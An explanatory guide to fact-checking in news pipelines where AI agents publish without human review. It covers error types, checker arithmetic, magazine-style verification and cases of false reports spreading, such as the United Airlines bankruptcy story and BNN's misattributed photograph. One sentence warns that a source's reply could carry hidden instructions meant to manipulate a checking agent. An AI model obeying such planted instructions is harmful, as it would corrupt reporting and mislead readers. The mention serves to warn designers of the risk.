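# Checking facts when AI agents publish without human review

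## How a news pipeline run by AI agents works, and the errors it makes

In a news pipeline run by AI agents, AI models monitor sources, choose stories, write them and put them online, doing work that reporters, editors and fact-checkers do in an ordinary newsroom. Journalists who cover outlets like this call them "AI-native newsrooms". Some have an editor who reads every story before it appears. Where nobody does, only a program or another AI model can catch a mistake before readers see it.

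An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as a web search or the software that posts articles to a website. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, distinguishes agents, which can do part of a journalist's job alone, from the writing assistants that publishers have tried for years, which help a journalist work faster. A *pipeline* is a chain of agents and ordinary programs, each working on the previous one's output, and a *handoff* is the point where one passes its output to the next. The publisher Mediahuis is testing such a chain for routine news. One agent may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts the copy, others handle fact-checking and legal review, and a human editor makes the final decision. That last step is a *human checkpoint*, where a person must approve a text before it goes out.

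Handoffs between agents are a weak point because each agent usually works only from what it receives. At the Tucson Daily Brief, a local news site in Arizona, software transcribes council meetings as they happen and a language model turns the transcript into a story, according to TWiT's *Building an AI-Driven Local Newspaper*, a summary of a podcast interview with the site's founder, Nicholas De Leon. If the transcription garbles a name or drops the word "not", the model that writes the story has no recording to check against and repeats the mistake in fluent prose. De Leon reviews these drafts before publication. Without his review, no later step would compare the story with what people said at the meeting.

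### The outlets that exist

For *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, Kahn (2026) interviewed five people who run such outlets. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published the feature in October 2026, and Nieman Lab republished it in December. Kahn cites a count of about 30 AI-native outlets worldwide from Jindex.ai, a database built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. These outlets are a small part of AI use in news. According to the newsletter News Machines, the same database lists 3,326 documented cases across 130 countries, and most publishers are still at low levels of adoption.

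The five outlets described in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) range from full human review to none. At Journal Métro in Montreal, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud verifies every AI draft before it appears. At the Tucson Daily Brief, De Leon edits and fact-checks every draft about a town meeting, while routine summaries of other outlets' news go out automatically. Moj Kraj, which covers more than 124 localities in Croatia, scores its drafts and publishes only those above a threshold. At RuntimeWire, a US technology site, founder Ryan Merket reads many stories before publication, but an AI editor publishes some without Merket's review. Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, has no human checkpoint. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, writes the rules and answers for the results but does not select, review or approve stories.

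The positions in the middle are less certain than those at the two ends. Kate Knibbs reported in WIRED in August 2026 that Merket usually reads a story before it goes out, while Ingram, in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, says many of the site's articles appear automatically or with minimal oversight. Accounts of Tucson also differ. Monroy, in *Catalina man uses AI journalism skills to create free Tucson news site*, reports that De Leon checks the facts two or three times before anything appears, which is hard to reconcile with automatic summaries. De Leon also told Monroy that he writes or edits about half the site himself and doubts he would be comfortable leaving all of it to AI.

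Volume probably explains part of the spread. *1 an du nouveau Métro* (Robichaud, 2026) counts just over 1,300 stories in the relaunched newspaper's first year, or three to four a day, which one editor can read with care. RuntimeWire published nearly 2,000 between May and August, or at least 20 a day, and Moj Kraj drafts about 100 a day. The AI is also cheap to run. TWiT puts the Tucson Daily Brief's cloud AI costs at roughly $40 a month. At that price, an editor's reading time is by far the most expensive part of the chain and the obvious thing to cut.

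### One story from source to publication

In August 2026, OpenAI gave a surprise talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas about a hacking incident that its AI agents had caused. RuntimeWire had nobody at the talk but published the news more than three hours before WIRED did. The story went through seven stages, and a person stepped in at two.

**Watching sources.** RuntimeWire's agents normally crawl court databases, company filings, web forums, social media and other news outlets. This time, Merket noticed an OpenAI executive posting about the conference and gave the agents the transcript of the talk while the talk was still going on.

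**Choosing stories.** Merket decided that the disclosure was news. At Redazione Zero, software makes this decision as well. Each morning two agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system then picks stories under a public charter that, among other things, rules out crime and court reporting.

**Researching.** The agents compared the transcript with information about the speakers, official material and existing records of the incident. Searching for documents and selecting which to use is called *retrieval*. Every later stage depends on it, because the agents cannot correct the draft using a document they did not retrieve.

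**Drafting.** A language model writes the article from the collected material. For checking, an article is a set of *claims*, single statements that can each be true or false. One sentence often contains several. "The council voted 6–1 on Tuesday to reject the contract" contains separate claims about the day, the count and the outcome, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

The article has to attribute its information to a source. *Tucson council rejects photo radar contract 6-1* (De Leon, 2026) credits the television station KVOA with reporting the vote, and links to both KVOA's story and the site's own report on the meeting. A reader or a program can follow these links, which are a simple form of *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. WIRED describes another AI-run site whose articles tend to name their sources without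 linking to them, so anyone checking a claim must first find the source page.

Attribution also covers the author, which outlets handle in very different ways. Merket signs every RuntimeWire story because he answers for it. Journal Métro puts an openly artificial byline, "Agent IA Journal Métro", on its machine-written stories. Karadeglija (2026), in *Fausse signature ou vrai robot?*, reported for the news agency La Presse Canadienne that a Canadian site named We News republishes other outlets' reporting under the names of invented journalists, with invented portraits.

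**Checking.** A *checker* is a program or AI model that tests a text for errors. If it can stop or change the text before the next step, it is also a *gate*. Redazione Zero's AI verifiers are gates because they block publication when they detect a problem. If a checker only logs its findings, the errors it finds can still reach readers.

The first version of the Black Hat story went live about six minutes after the agents received the transcript. On other days, the AI editor publishes a story without Merket's review if the agents rate its legal risk as low, and Merket reads it afterwards. Legal risk is a poor measure of accuracy, because an error such as a wrong figure for a startup's funding round is unlikely to bring a lawsuit.

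The article showed signs of haste. WIRED, which had just been beaten to the story, pointed out a typo in the subheading and an odd emphasis on the agents *rebuilding* a message board, when the bigger news was that they had created one at all. Misplaced emphasis is harder to detect than a typo, because a checker that reviews an article claim by claim can pass a story in which every claim is true but the main point is missing.

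### Six kinds of error

How a false claim gets into an article largely determines what is needed to find it. The table illustrates this with invented mistakes about the Tucson vote; the Tucson Daily Brief made none of them. On Tuesday, December 1, 2026, the city council voted 6–1 to reject a contract for traffic cameras. A month earlier, voters had approved Proposition 319, which bars governments in the state from using such cameras unless they sign a vendor contract by December 31. In the last column, "the world" means evidence beyond the article and its sources, such as the council's minutes or a call to the city clerk.

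| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Invented example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A model makes up a fact, a quotation or a source | The article quotes a resident who does not exist | The source, if the article names one; otherwise the world |
| Misreading | The source is right and the article distorts it | "Voters banned traffic cameras outright", with no mention of the exception | The source |
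| Wrong attribution | The article credits a statement to the wrong person or outlet | The article credits KVOA's report to a different station | The source |
| Outdated information | The claim used to be true | On Wednesday the article still has the council about to consider the contract | Sometimes the source's date; otherwise the world |
| Error already in the source | The article faithfully repeats a mistake | A station reports the vote as 5–2 and the article copies it | The world |
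| Planted falsehood | Someone publishes a false report so that others will repeat it | A forged city press release announces a signed contract | The world |

A checker that reads only the finished article can find a headline that contradicts the body, an impossible date, or a quotation with no source, and these occasionally reveal a fabrication. But language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so a well-made error of any of the six kinds leaves no sign in the article. This is why no row of the table has "the text" in its last column.

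Fabrication is the error most people associate with AI. Researchers often call it "hallucination", and sometimes use the word for misreadings too, but the two need different checks. A checker may be able to catch a fabricated quotation just by searching the cited page for the words. In a misreading, the page exists and deals with the right subject, and many of the words may match, so the checker has to compare meanings. Abu-Fadel reports that Redazione Zero has had to publish a correction after misinterpreting a fact-check. Fact-checks are easy for such a system to misread because they repeat a false claim in order to reject it, and a summary that keeps the claim but omits the verdict reverses the source's meaning.

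Checking an article against its source can't catch an error in the source. In a sense it makes matters worse, because the article passes the check and the error now carries a citation. Finding the error takes a second source with a different *origin*, meaning the place where the information first appeared. Ten websites that rewrote one agency report all have the same origin. Automated writing makes shared origins harder to see. In a forthcoming paper that WIRED describes, Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University and a colleague tested tools such as ChatGPT and Claude on four topics and found that the tools surfaced AI-written sources 16 percent of the time. Such a source may be accurate, but it may well be a rewrite of something else, and a pipeline that counts it as independent confirmation could be counting the same report twice.

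People who plant falsehoods want them to get past checks. In autumn 2026 several Canadian outlets withdrew articles by "Daniel Robson", who did not appear to be a real journalist. According to Karadeglija, the decisive moment for Les Perreaux, the editor of the magazine *Policy Options*, came when an editor at *Türkiye Today* mentioned that Robson had refused a video call. Perreaux then went back through the correspondence and found signs of AI-generated material. Robson's conduct raised the alarm, and checking the articles against their sources would not have revealed it. Someone who plants a story can also fake its confirmation with a second website or a forged document, so the methods that catch honest mistakes are less effective against planted stories.

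### Counting errors on an invented pipeline

Kahn's feature does not audit the accuracy of the five outlets, as Abu-Fadel points out, so it gives no error rate. The arithmetic of checking is also easier to follow with an invented pipeline. Suppose one drafts 50 articles a day with 20 checkable claims in each, and 30 of those 1,000 claims are wrong. The volume is realistic, between RuntimeWire's output and Moj Kraj's drafts, but the 30 is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If a person needed three minutes to check each claim, a day's output would take 50 hours to check, which is why an operator might want to do without human checkers.

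With a 3 percent error rate, each claim has a 97 percent chance of being right. If the errors fall at random, the chance that all 20 claims in an article are right is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent. The other 46 percent of articles, about 23 of the 50, contain at least one error. Real errors often cluster, because one bad transcript can cause many errors in the same article. Fewer articles then contain errors, but each of those contains more of them.

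A checker's *miss rate* is the share of wrong claims that it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct claims that it flags as wrong. If a checker has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent (again, invented figures), it catches 24 of the 30 wrong claims and misses 6. It also flags 97 of the 970 correct claims. That makes 121 flags in a day, of which only about one in five points to a real error.

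The miss rate and the false alarm rate are useful only together, because a checker can get a miss rate of zero by flagging everything or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 30 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker that flags nothing is right about the other 970, so its maker could truthfully advertise 97 percent accuracy.

When an editor reviews the flags, they spend some hours on the 97 false alarms. Without an editor, the pipeline needs a rule for handling flags. The simplest rule is to hold back every flagged article, but if the flags fall at random, this would block about 46 of the day's 50 articles.

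## What human fact-checkers do, and which of their checks software can perform

Time magazine, which began in 1923, gathered other outlets' reporting and edited it into short items, much as many AI-run news sites do today. Its founders added a research department to verify every printed word, which Columbia Journalism Review identifies with what people now call fact-checking. The full name, *editorial fact-checking*, distinguishes this work from that of groups such as PolitiFact, which check what politicians have already said in public.

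### The magazine model and the newspaper model

*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways of organising fact-checking. In the *magazine model*, a checker who had no part in the reporting goes through the finished piece line by line and compares each claim with the writer's source material. The checker may also interview the sources again or look for new ones.

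The New Yorker has the best-known fact-checking department. *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture by Canby, the department's head, describes the procedure. The checker first asks the writer how the piece came together and collects the books, clippings, phone numbers, notes and tapes behind it. The checker then goes through the piece's individual claims. If the writer relied on a geological survey, the checker looks at whether the writer read it correctly. If a novelist writes that his father ran for Parliament in 1950, the checker finds out whether it was really 1949 or 1951.

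Checkers then phone the people quoted. They go over the information in the quotations but never read the quotations aloud, because people who dislike how they sound tend to deny having said them. The magazine prefers to use both the calls and the writer's notes, since notes can be wrong too. Checkers also raise problems that they would miss by checking each fact separately. Canby told Columbia Journalism Review that they object when an argument has "egregious missing ingredients".

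Human fact-checking is slow even when the writer has made no mistakes. The sources for Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War filled 25 file cabinets. Canby and another checker spent two months on excerpts from the book and found nothing to change.

In the *newspaper model*, the reporter is mostly responsible for accuracy. Editors challenge doubtful claims but don't check every line. Copy editors may check spellings, statistics and place names against written sources, but they don't usually call anyone. Daily news has to move faster than a magazine, and it relies more on corrections after publication. An executive producer at the US broadcaster NPR told WNYC Studios that this was why its programme had begun running letters segments nearly every day.

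The magazine model is the less common of the two. Of the science outlets that Borel and colleagues surveyed, 34 percent assigned checking to designated fact-checkers, 15 percent to copy editors, and the rest to some combination of journalists and editors. About half did not check aggregated content, which is what Time set up its department to check and what AI pipelines mostly produce.

An AI checker that compares every claim with its source does the desk work of the magazine model but not the phone calls. It is appealing because checking by hand is expensive. Borel and colleagues put average pay for fact-checkers at $27.76 to $34.27 an hour, so the invented pipeline's 50 hours of daily checking would cost roughly $1,400 to $1,700 a day.

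### What counts as enough evidence

The *two-source rule* requires a reporter to confirm a claim with a second source, who knows it independently of the first, before publishing it. In 2023 the New York Times relied on one anonymous source when it wrongly placed a college basketball player at the scene of a fatal shooting. The player's father denied it after publication. In August 2026 a jury awarded the player $9.25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *New York Times Loses First Defamation Suit in 50 Years*. The paper might have avoided the mistake if it had found a second witness or obtained the father's denial before publication.

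Journalists also prefer first-hand sources, such as a court filing, a recording or a witness, to second-hand accounts. Each retelling can introduce an error, and later retellings rarely remove it. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites German research in which about 90 percent of news-agency reports were correct, but newspapers spread the errors in the rest without fixing them.

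The *right of reply* gives people a chance to answer an accusation before it is published. This is partly for fairness, but it is also a check, because the accused often know something that nobody else does. Canby wanted people in a piece to be able to offer "some wild-card reason" not to publish it. He compared calling them to setting off controlled explosions, which is better done before publication than after.

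### How often newspapers get it wrong

Researchers usually measure newspaper accuracy by asking the people in the stories. For a study published in 2005, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers, each to its main source, with a questionnaire. About 68 percent replied, and they reported at least one factual error, such as a wrong name or a misquotation, in 48 percent of the stories they reviewed. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the figure rises to 61 percent if it includes "subjective" errors, meaning statements that are technically correct but misleading. The study's summary table, reproduced by Stray, gives an average of 1.36 errors per story.

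Most of these errors were small. Sources gave the factual ones an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some may not have been errors, because earlier research found that reporters often disputed their sources' complaints. But sources may also have missed errors, because they can judge only the parts of a story that they know about.

Newer surveys give similar results. In 2008, Porlezza and colleagues used the same method in Switzerland and found factual errors in 60 percent of 504 stories. Their Italian figure, 52 percent, is much less reliable because only 15 percent of sources replied. In a 2009 Irish study, the researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves instead of relying on sources' opinions, and found at least one error in 29 of them (54 percent).

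An estimated 46 percent of the invented pipeline's articles contain an error before any checking, close to the 48 percent that Maier found in stories that newspapers had already edited and printed. The comparison is rough, because a source may report a misspelling that a list of checkable claims would leave out. Still, the right baseline for an automated newsroom is a human newsroom that makes errors.

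Newspapers also corrected few of their errors. In a second study in 2007, Maier surveyed 3,600 sources. About 69 percent responded, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, according to Slate. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or just under 2 percent, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2 percent of its flawed stories. Maier assumed that the sources were right, so the true correction rate may be somewhat higher.

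One reason is that few people complain. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one in ten sources who found errors told the newspaper about them. Complaints about 130 stories led to only four corrections. An operator who counts on readers to report mistakes should therefore expect to hear about a small minority of them.

Maier also says that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. Software can do the rechecking. It's less clear what accountability would mean for an agent, which has no reputation or job to lose, so the operator has to be held accountable instead.

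### When people review text that AI has touched

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI reshapes reality, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one quotation, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, a US military research agency. Within two days, the Times published a front-page story about quotations made up by AI. Eventually, 26 of the book's quotations failed verification.

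The manuscript of *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says that editors and proofreaders challenged citations, and that AI errors such as dead links, false document identifiers, and quotations with no source were easy to spot. Some errors that looked plausible remained. Rosenbaum also says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, checking quotations only when they first entered the manuscript would not have been enough.

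This account comes from an author defending a damaged book, though it doesn't flatter the author. It also describes editing rather than magazine-style checking. Book publishers seldom pay for fact-checkers, and someone who compared every quotation with its source would probably have found most of the 26.

AI also makes errors in short texts. The Daily Beast, a US news site, experimented with AI for its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that an error got through despite the site's guardrails. When Columbia Journalism Review tested several AI models, all but one wrote better short summaries than people did, with almost no fabrications, although the long summaries were poor. A low error rate may make human review less effective, because an editor who has read a hundred correct summaries has little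 reason to read the next one carefully.

Reporters can miss errors that a model introduces, even in stories they wrote themselves. McClatchy, a US newspaper chain, uses an AI tool to produce alternative versions of its journalists' stories. In April 2026 the tool wrote a version of a Sacramento Bee story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026), one sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The paper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction. McClatchy describes the problem differently, saying that an editor found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

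*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such failures in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a larger case. The technology site CNET published 77 AI-drafted explainers that its editors had outlined, expanded, edited and approved. After an audit, it corrected 41 of them, more than half, though its editor-in-chief said that only a small number needed substantial correction.

These cases are all failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often human review fails. But they are a reason not to treat human review as a guarantee. A reviewer who only checks whether the text makes sense will miss a false sentence that sounds plausible. Catching it requires comparing the sentence with the evidence, and software can do some of that comparison better than people can.

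### Checks that software can do exactly

Some checks have a fixed procedure and a definite answer. Given a trustworthy reference, a program can do them without a language model and get the same result every time.

**Names and titles.** A program can compare every name in an article with a list, such as the city's page of council members. It will detect a wrong letter in the fortieth name as easily as in the first, though a tired copy editor might miss it.

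A program can check arithmetic by recalculating percentages, totals and differences. It can also add up the votes in a 6–1 result and compare the total of seven with the attendance in the minutes.

The Sacramento Bee's AI-produced evening roundups have mixed up the days of the week. A calendar lookup would catch this mistake wherever an article gives both the day and the date. For example, it would show that December 1, 2026 was a Tuesday.

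**Wording.** A program can search a source for the words of a quotation, allowing for small differences such as punctuation. In spring 2026 the New York Times attributed a remark about "turncoats" to a March speech by the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The remark was an AI-generated summary of his views, and the newspaper took more than two weeks to correct the error. A search of the speech would have shown within seconds that the words weren't in it.

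A program can compare a draft with its source exactly and still approve an error. If the city's page still lists a member who has resigned, the program will approve an outdated title. The program also has to be given the right facts to compare. A language model may first have to work out that "the council rejected the contract by a margin of five" refers to the 6–1 vote, and it can get that wrong.

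Designers can make more of these checks possible by changing how the pipeline writes. After a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica published fabricated quotations, the site banned the use of AI tools to generate, extract or summarise material it attributes to a named source. A pipeline without reporters can't fully follow that rule, but it could let a model choose a passage and have an ordinary program, rather than the model, copy the words into the article.

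### Checks that software does with error

Most of the remaining desk work is checking whether the source supports the claim, which requires comparing their meanings. In the Sacramento Bee case, the details may all have been in the reporters' material, and the error was connecting them to the wrong woman.

A language model can make these judgements, but unlike a calendar lookup, it will sometimes get them wrong. It can also apply the two-source rule, but it will sometimes make mistakes there too, because it has to work out where each article got its information.

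Maier's US survey gives an idea of how much work falls into each group. The figures in the table below come from Porlezza and colleagues. The shares overlap because one story can contain several kinds of error.

| Error reported by sources | Share of US stories | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | Judge with error, if the information is in documents it has; otherwise someone has to ask |
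| Quotation distorted | 21.3% | Judge with error, by reading the surrounding passage |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | Check exactly against a reliable text; without a text or recording, only people who were there can help |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | Judge with error |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | Judge with error, by comparing it with the article and sources |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | Check sums and copying exactly; judge with error what the number refers to |
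| Misspelling | 10.0% | Check most cases exactly against a dictionary or list |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | Check exactly against a current staff list |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | Check exactly against a list, if it is clear who is meant |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | Check exactly against a calendar or official record |

The simplest checks mostly catch the less common errors, but they are worth running because they take almost no resources and the people affected care about the results. US sources rated the severity of wrong names and dates at 3.1 out of 7, above the average for factual errors. But a pipeline that ran only these checks would not catch missing information, the most frequent complaint.

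Misquotation is the one common error on which an AI pipeline might have an advantage. Newspaper reporters often quote from interviews, sometimes with only scribbled notes as a record. A pipeline that quotes only published documents can always search the source for the quoted words. However, it can't quote anything that hasn't already been published, and a document may itself misquote the speaker.

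### Checks that need people or places

Some facts are not in any document that a program could retrieve. Long Lead's *Everything is a big secret* describes how the fact-checker Jameson Francisque verified a long story about Canaan, in Haiti, where official documentation is limited. Francisque had to find people and talk to them, and unreliable internet connections made some hard to reach. A program searching for records of the same events would find little, but that would not mean the events hadn't happened.

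In other cases, documents exist but are false. Tobitt describes a Toronto editor who became suspicious of a freelance writer and contacted people quoted in the writer's earlier articles. They said they had never spoken to the writer. A quotation like that can match its published source word for word, and only the person supposedly quoted can say that the interview never happened.

Even official sources need checking. In May 2026, several British newspapers reported that Thai police officers dressed in drag had caught a drug dealer. The picture came from a police station's own Facebook page, but someone had used AI to add the clothes and a dancer, as the page later said. The newspapers might have learned this by phoning the station before publication.

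### When an agent asks for comment

Agents can send emails and place calls, and The Wire by Acutus, a news site, already uses AI interviewers. Emailing or calling a source may be enough to check a simple fact. For example, an agent could email the Tucson city clerk to ask whether the vote was 6–1, and a reply from the clerk's official address would be good evidence.

Accusations are harder because the accused person needs to learn what the accusation is and have time to answer, and the answer has to be able to change or stop the article. Suppose a draft says that a council member took money from the camera vendor. (This is invented, like the other mistakes about the vote.) If an agent emails the member at 9:00 and the pipeline publishes at 9:06, "did not respond to a request for comment" is literally true, but readers learn nothing from it. RuntimeWire published its Black Hat story about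 that quickly, so the timing is plausible. A mandatory waiting period would fix this, but it would slow publication, and such sites compete on speed.

The council member's failure to reply is also weaker evidence when the request came from an AI agent, because the member may take the message for spam or a scam, or may refuse to discuss an accusation with software. An honest article would say that an AI agent made the request, and when. Including the name and phone number of a person who can act on the reply would also improve the request, because someone falsely accused needs to reach a person who can withdraw the accusation.

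If an answer arrives, the agent has to decide what to do with it. A denial doesn't prove the claim is false, and a document attached to it could be genuine or forged. The member might ask for another day to find bank records, or explain that publication would put a relative in danger. Canby's "wild-card" reasons are by definition those no rule covers, and an experienced checker would take them to an editor. An agent in a pipeline without people has nobody to ask. The message it is reading comes from someone with a strong interest in stopping the story, and could contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

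The council member's office might also use an AI assistant to answer its mail. The pipeline could then record a request for comment and a reply even though the member had never heard of the accusation. Redazione Zero avoids some of this problem by excluding crime and court reporting, where the right of reply often matters most.

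## Cases in which automated systems passed a false report along

A false report can travel further when automated systems take material from one another. A system that repeats a report usually has less evidence about it than the system that first published it, and may treat the earlier publication as a reason to trust the report. This happened with a story about an airline in 2008, long before language models wrote news. In three later cases, an AI system produced the false text or picture.

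### United Airlines: an old story with a new date

On December 10, 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The report was true, and the company later recovered. The article stayed in an online database shared by the Tribune Company's newspapers, including the Sun-Sentinel in Florida.

The article received one visit just after 1 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday, September 7, 2008, when hardly anyone else was reading the Sun-Sentinel's business pages. In a press release that Padgett (2008) reposted, the Tribune Company said it believed this single visit had put the article on the newspaper's list of most viewed business stories.

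Google News, which collects articles from news sites automatically, checked the Sun-Sentinel's business page at 1:17 a.m. and found no link to the United story. When it checked again at 1:36, the link was there, and it fetched the article 19 seconds later. In *Update on United Airlines story*, Cohen (2008) explained on Google's behalf that the article had no date of its own, but the page had that day's date at the top. Google News therefore indexed the story as new. Readers could find it by searching, though it never appeared on Google News's headline pages.

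Little happened for the next 33 hours. On Monday morning, a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a small investment newsletter, ran a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008". The newsletter's publisher, Richard Lehmann, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008) that the reporter took the story for fresh news because of the date and because the page also carried an item about Hurricane Ike, which was then current.

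The newsletter supplied items to Bloomberg, whose terminals many traders use. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, reconstructs what followed.

| Eastern time, September 8 | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The newsletter sends Bloomberg a summary with a link | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
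| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq stock exchange halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports the airline's denial | halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg explains that the story dates from December 2002 | halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |

(The Los Angeles Times puts the newsletter's post at about 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is probably a slip for Eastern. By 11 a.m. Pacific, Bloomberg had long since corrected the story.)

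At the low, United had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. Four other airlines also fell, by 26 to 32 percent at their lowest points, bringing the combined loss to about $3.5 billion. Most of this value returned within hours, but Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, so an investor who sold 1,000 shares of United at the low received $3,000 for shares worth nearly $12,000 seven minutes earlier.

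The correction didn't fully restore United's share price, which closed 11.2 percent below its previous close. Carvalho and colleagues estimated where the price would have been without the false story, using the stock market, an airline index and the price of oil. The shares took until the seventh day to get back to that level. The economists tested several explanations for the delay and found no evidence for any of them.

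A United spokesman stopped the story when he saw the headline and told Bloomberg that it was wrong. Bloomberg reported the denial 23 minutes after the newsletter's post, but nearly 34 hours after Google News had indexed the article. The share price had already climbed back to about $8 when trading stopped, so some traders may have doubted the story sooner, or they may have just thought the shares were cheap.

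The two companies blamed each other. Tribune first suggested that Google had found the old story and sent it enough readers to make it "most viewed". Google's records contradict this, because its first referral came at 1:39 a.m., three minutes after its program found the story on the list. *Tribune Co. now blames Google for problems with United Air story* (Talking Biz News, 2008) reports Tribune's later claim that it had asked Google months earlier to stop collecting its newspapers' stories because Google's program couldn't distinguish breaking news from frequently viewed articles. Tribune also said that the same program had visited the article on September 2 and 3 and apparently treated it as old. According to Cohen, Google News first fetched it on September 7, and neither company has reconciled the two versions.

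Both programs did roughly what their designers intended. The Sun-Sentinel's list was supposed to show the stories people were reading, old or new, and Google News was supposed to find new links on news sites. The mistake arose because Google's program classified the story as new based on its place on the list and the date on the page.

The Sun-Sentinel could have prevented the error at the start by showing the article's original publication date on the page, which would have given Google's program the right date to read. A minimum number of visits for the "most viewed" list would probably have worked too. Later in the chain, Google News could have recorded the date as unknown when the article didn't have one. A pipeline that replaces missing dates with today's date will make old news look new.

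Even after that, the article contained enough evidence to show that it was old. It mentioned a share price of 97 cents when United was trading at around $12, and a program could have compared the two figures instantly. Tribune, quoted by the legal news site Out-Law, noted that the readers' comments under the story were dated 2002. The newsletter's human reporter could have noticed all this but relied on the same misleading date as the software.

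### BNN Breaking: a photograph of the wrong man

BNN Breaking was a news site based in Hong Kong that claimed 10 million visitors a month. The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024) describes how it worked, mostly from former employees' accounts. Staff uploaded other outlets' articles to an AI tool, which paraphrased them for BNN to publish. Employees checked the results for errors at first, but eventually the tool was producing hundreds or even thousands of stories a day, far more than they could check. By then, the software was also putting employees' names on stories at random.

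On October 11, 2023, BNN published an article headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". The trial was real. The photograph above the article showed Dave Fanning, an Irish DJ and talk-show host who had nothing to do with it. (The court later acquitted the actual defendant, whom Irish media may not name.)

It isn't certain how the photograph got there. Kasturi Chakraborty, the journalist named in the byline, told The New York Times that AI had generated the article and that the byline was chosen at random. The newspaper infers that the system, which had no name to work with, paired the text with a picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster". BNN never gave an explanation.

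Microsoft's news portal, MSN, carried the article the same day. Microsoft had licensed stories from BNN, as it had from Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, and shared the advertising revenue. The story appeared for hours on the default homepage for users of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland. Microsoft says it selected MSN stories using both automated systems and human review, but it didn't comment on this one, so it's unclear whether anyone at the company looked at the article before promoting it.

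Fanning heard from many people who had seen the story. Chakraborty, who by this account had written none of it, received an email saying "You should be utterly ashamed of yourself." The story disappeared on October 12, after Fanning's solicitor, Paul Meagher, contacted Microsoft. The false report had been public for about a day, and for much of that time it was shown to the audience most likely to recognise Fanning.

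A fairly simple check could have caught this error. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the article said the defendant's identity was "withheld due to legal restrictions". An article that can't name a defendant should not show the defendant's face, so the picture contradicted the text whoever was in it. A rule that a crime story may show a person only if the source article identifies that person as the defendant would have stopped the error at BNN, before the story reached MSN. Checking only the text would have missed the problem, because the text was not about Fanning.

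BNN had a rule for deciding which stories people should check. Its founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, told one employee to concentrate on those with many readers, such as the ones MSN republished. This is a sensible use of an editor's time if the aim is to limit how long a mistake stays up, but it is a flawed way to prevent harm because a story has to reach many people before it qualifies for checking.

MSN could also have applied the photograph rule, or held any story accusing someone of a crime until an editor had seen it. Instead, it seems to have relied on its licence agreement with the publisher rather than checking the story. Other safeguards also failed to distinguish BNN from ordinary news sites. Google News often listed BNN's articles, and The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian linked to some of them.

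Fanning sued for defamation. At a hearing in January 2024, reported by The Irish Times (2024), his barrister called the case "the new frontier of libel law" and said his side suspected a flaw in automated news aggregation. The judge, Cian Ferriter, said this would be "quite a shocking state of affairs" if true, but stressed that he was expressing no view. He allowed Fanning's lawyers to serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong. He put off deciding whether they could also serve it on Microsoft Corporation in the United States, because there was no evidence yet that the parent company, rather than its Irish subsidiary, had published the article.

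The subsidiary argued in its defence that it was an intermediary under the European Union's e-commerce directive, which limits the liability of companies that merely carry or store other people's content. Fanning's lawyers replied that the court would need to know who writes and selects what appears on MSN. If a company that republishes news can choose stories by software, put them on a homepage and still count as an intermediary, it has less reason to pay for checking. The court does not appear to have settled the question, and no judgment or settlement seems to have become public as of December 2026.

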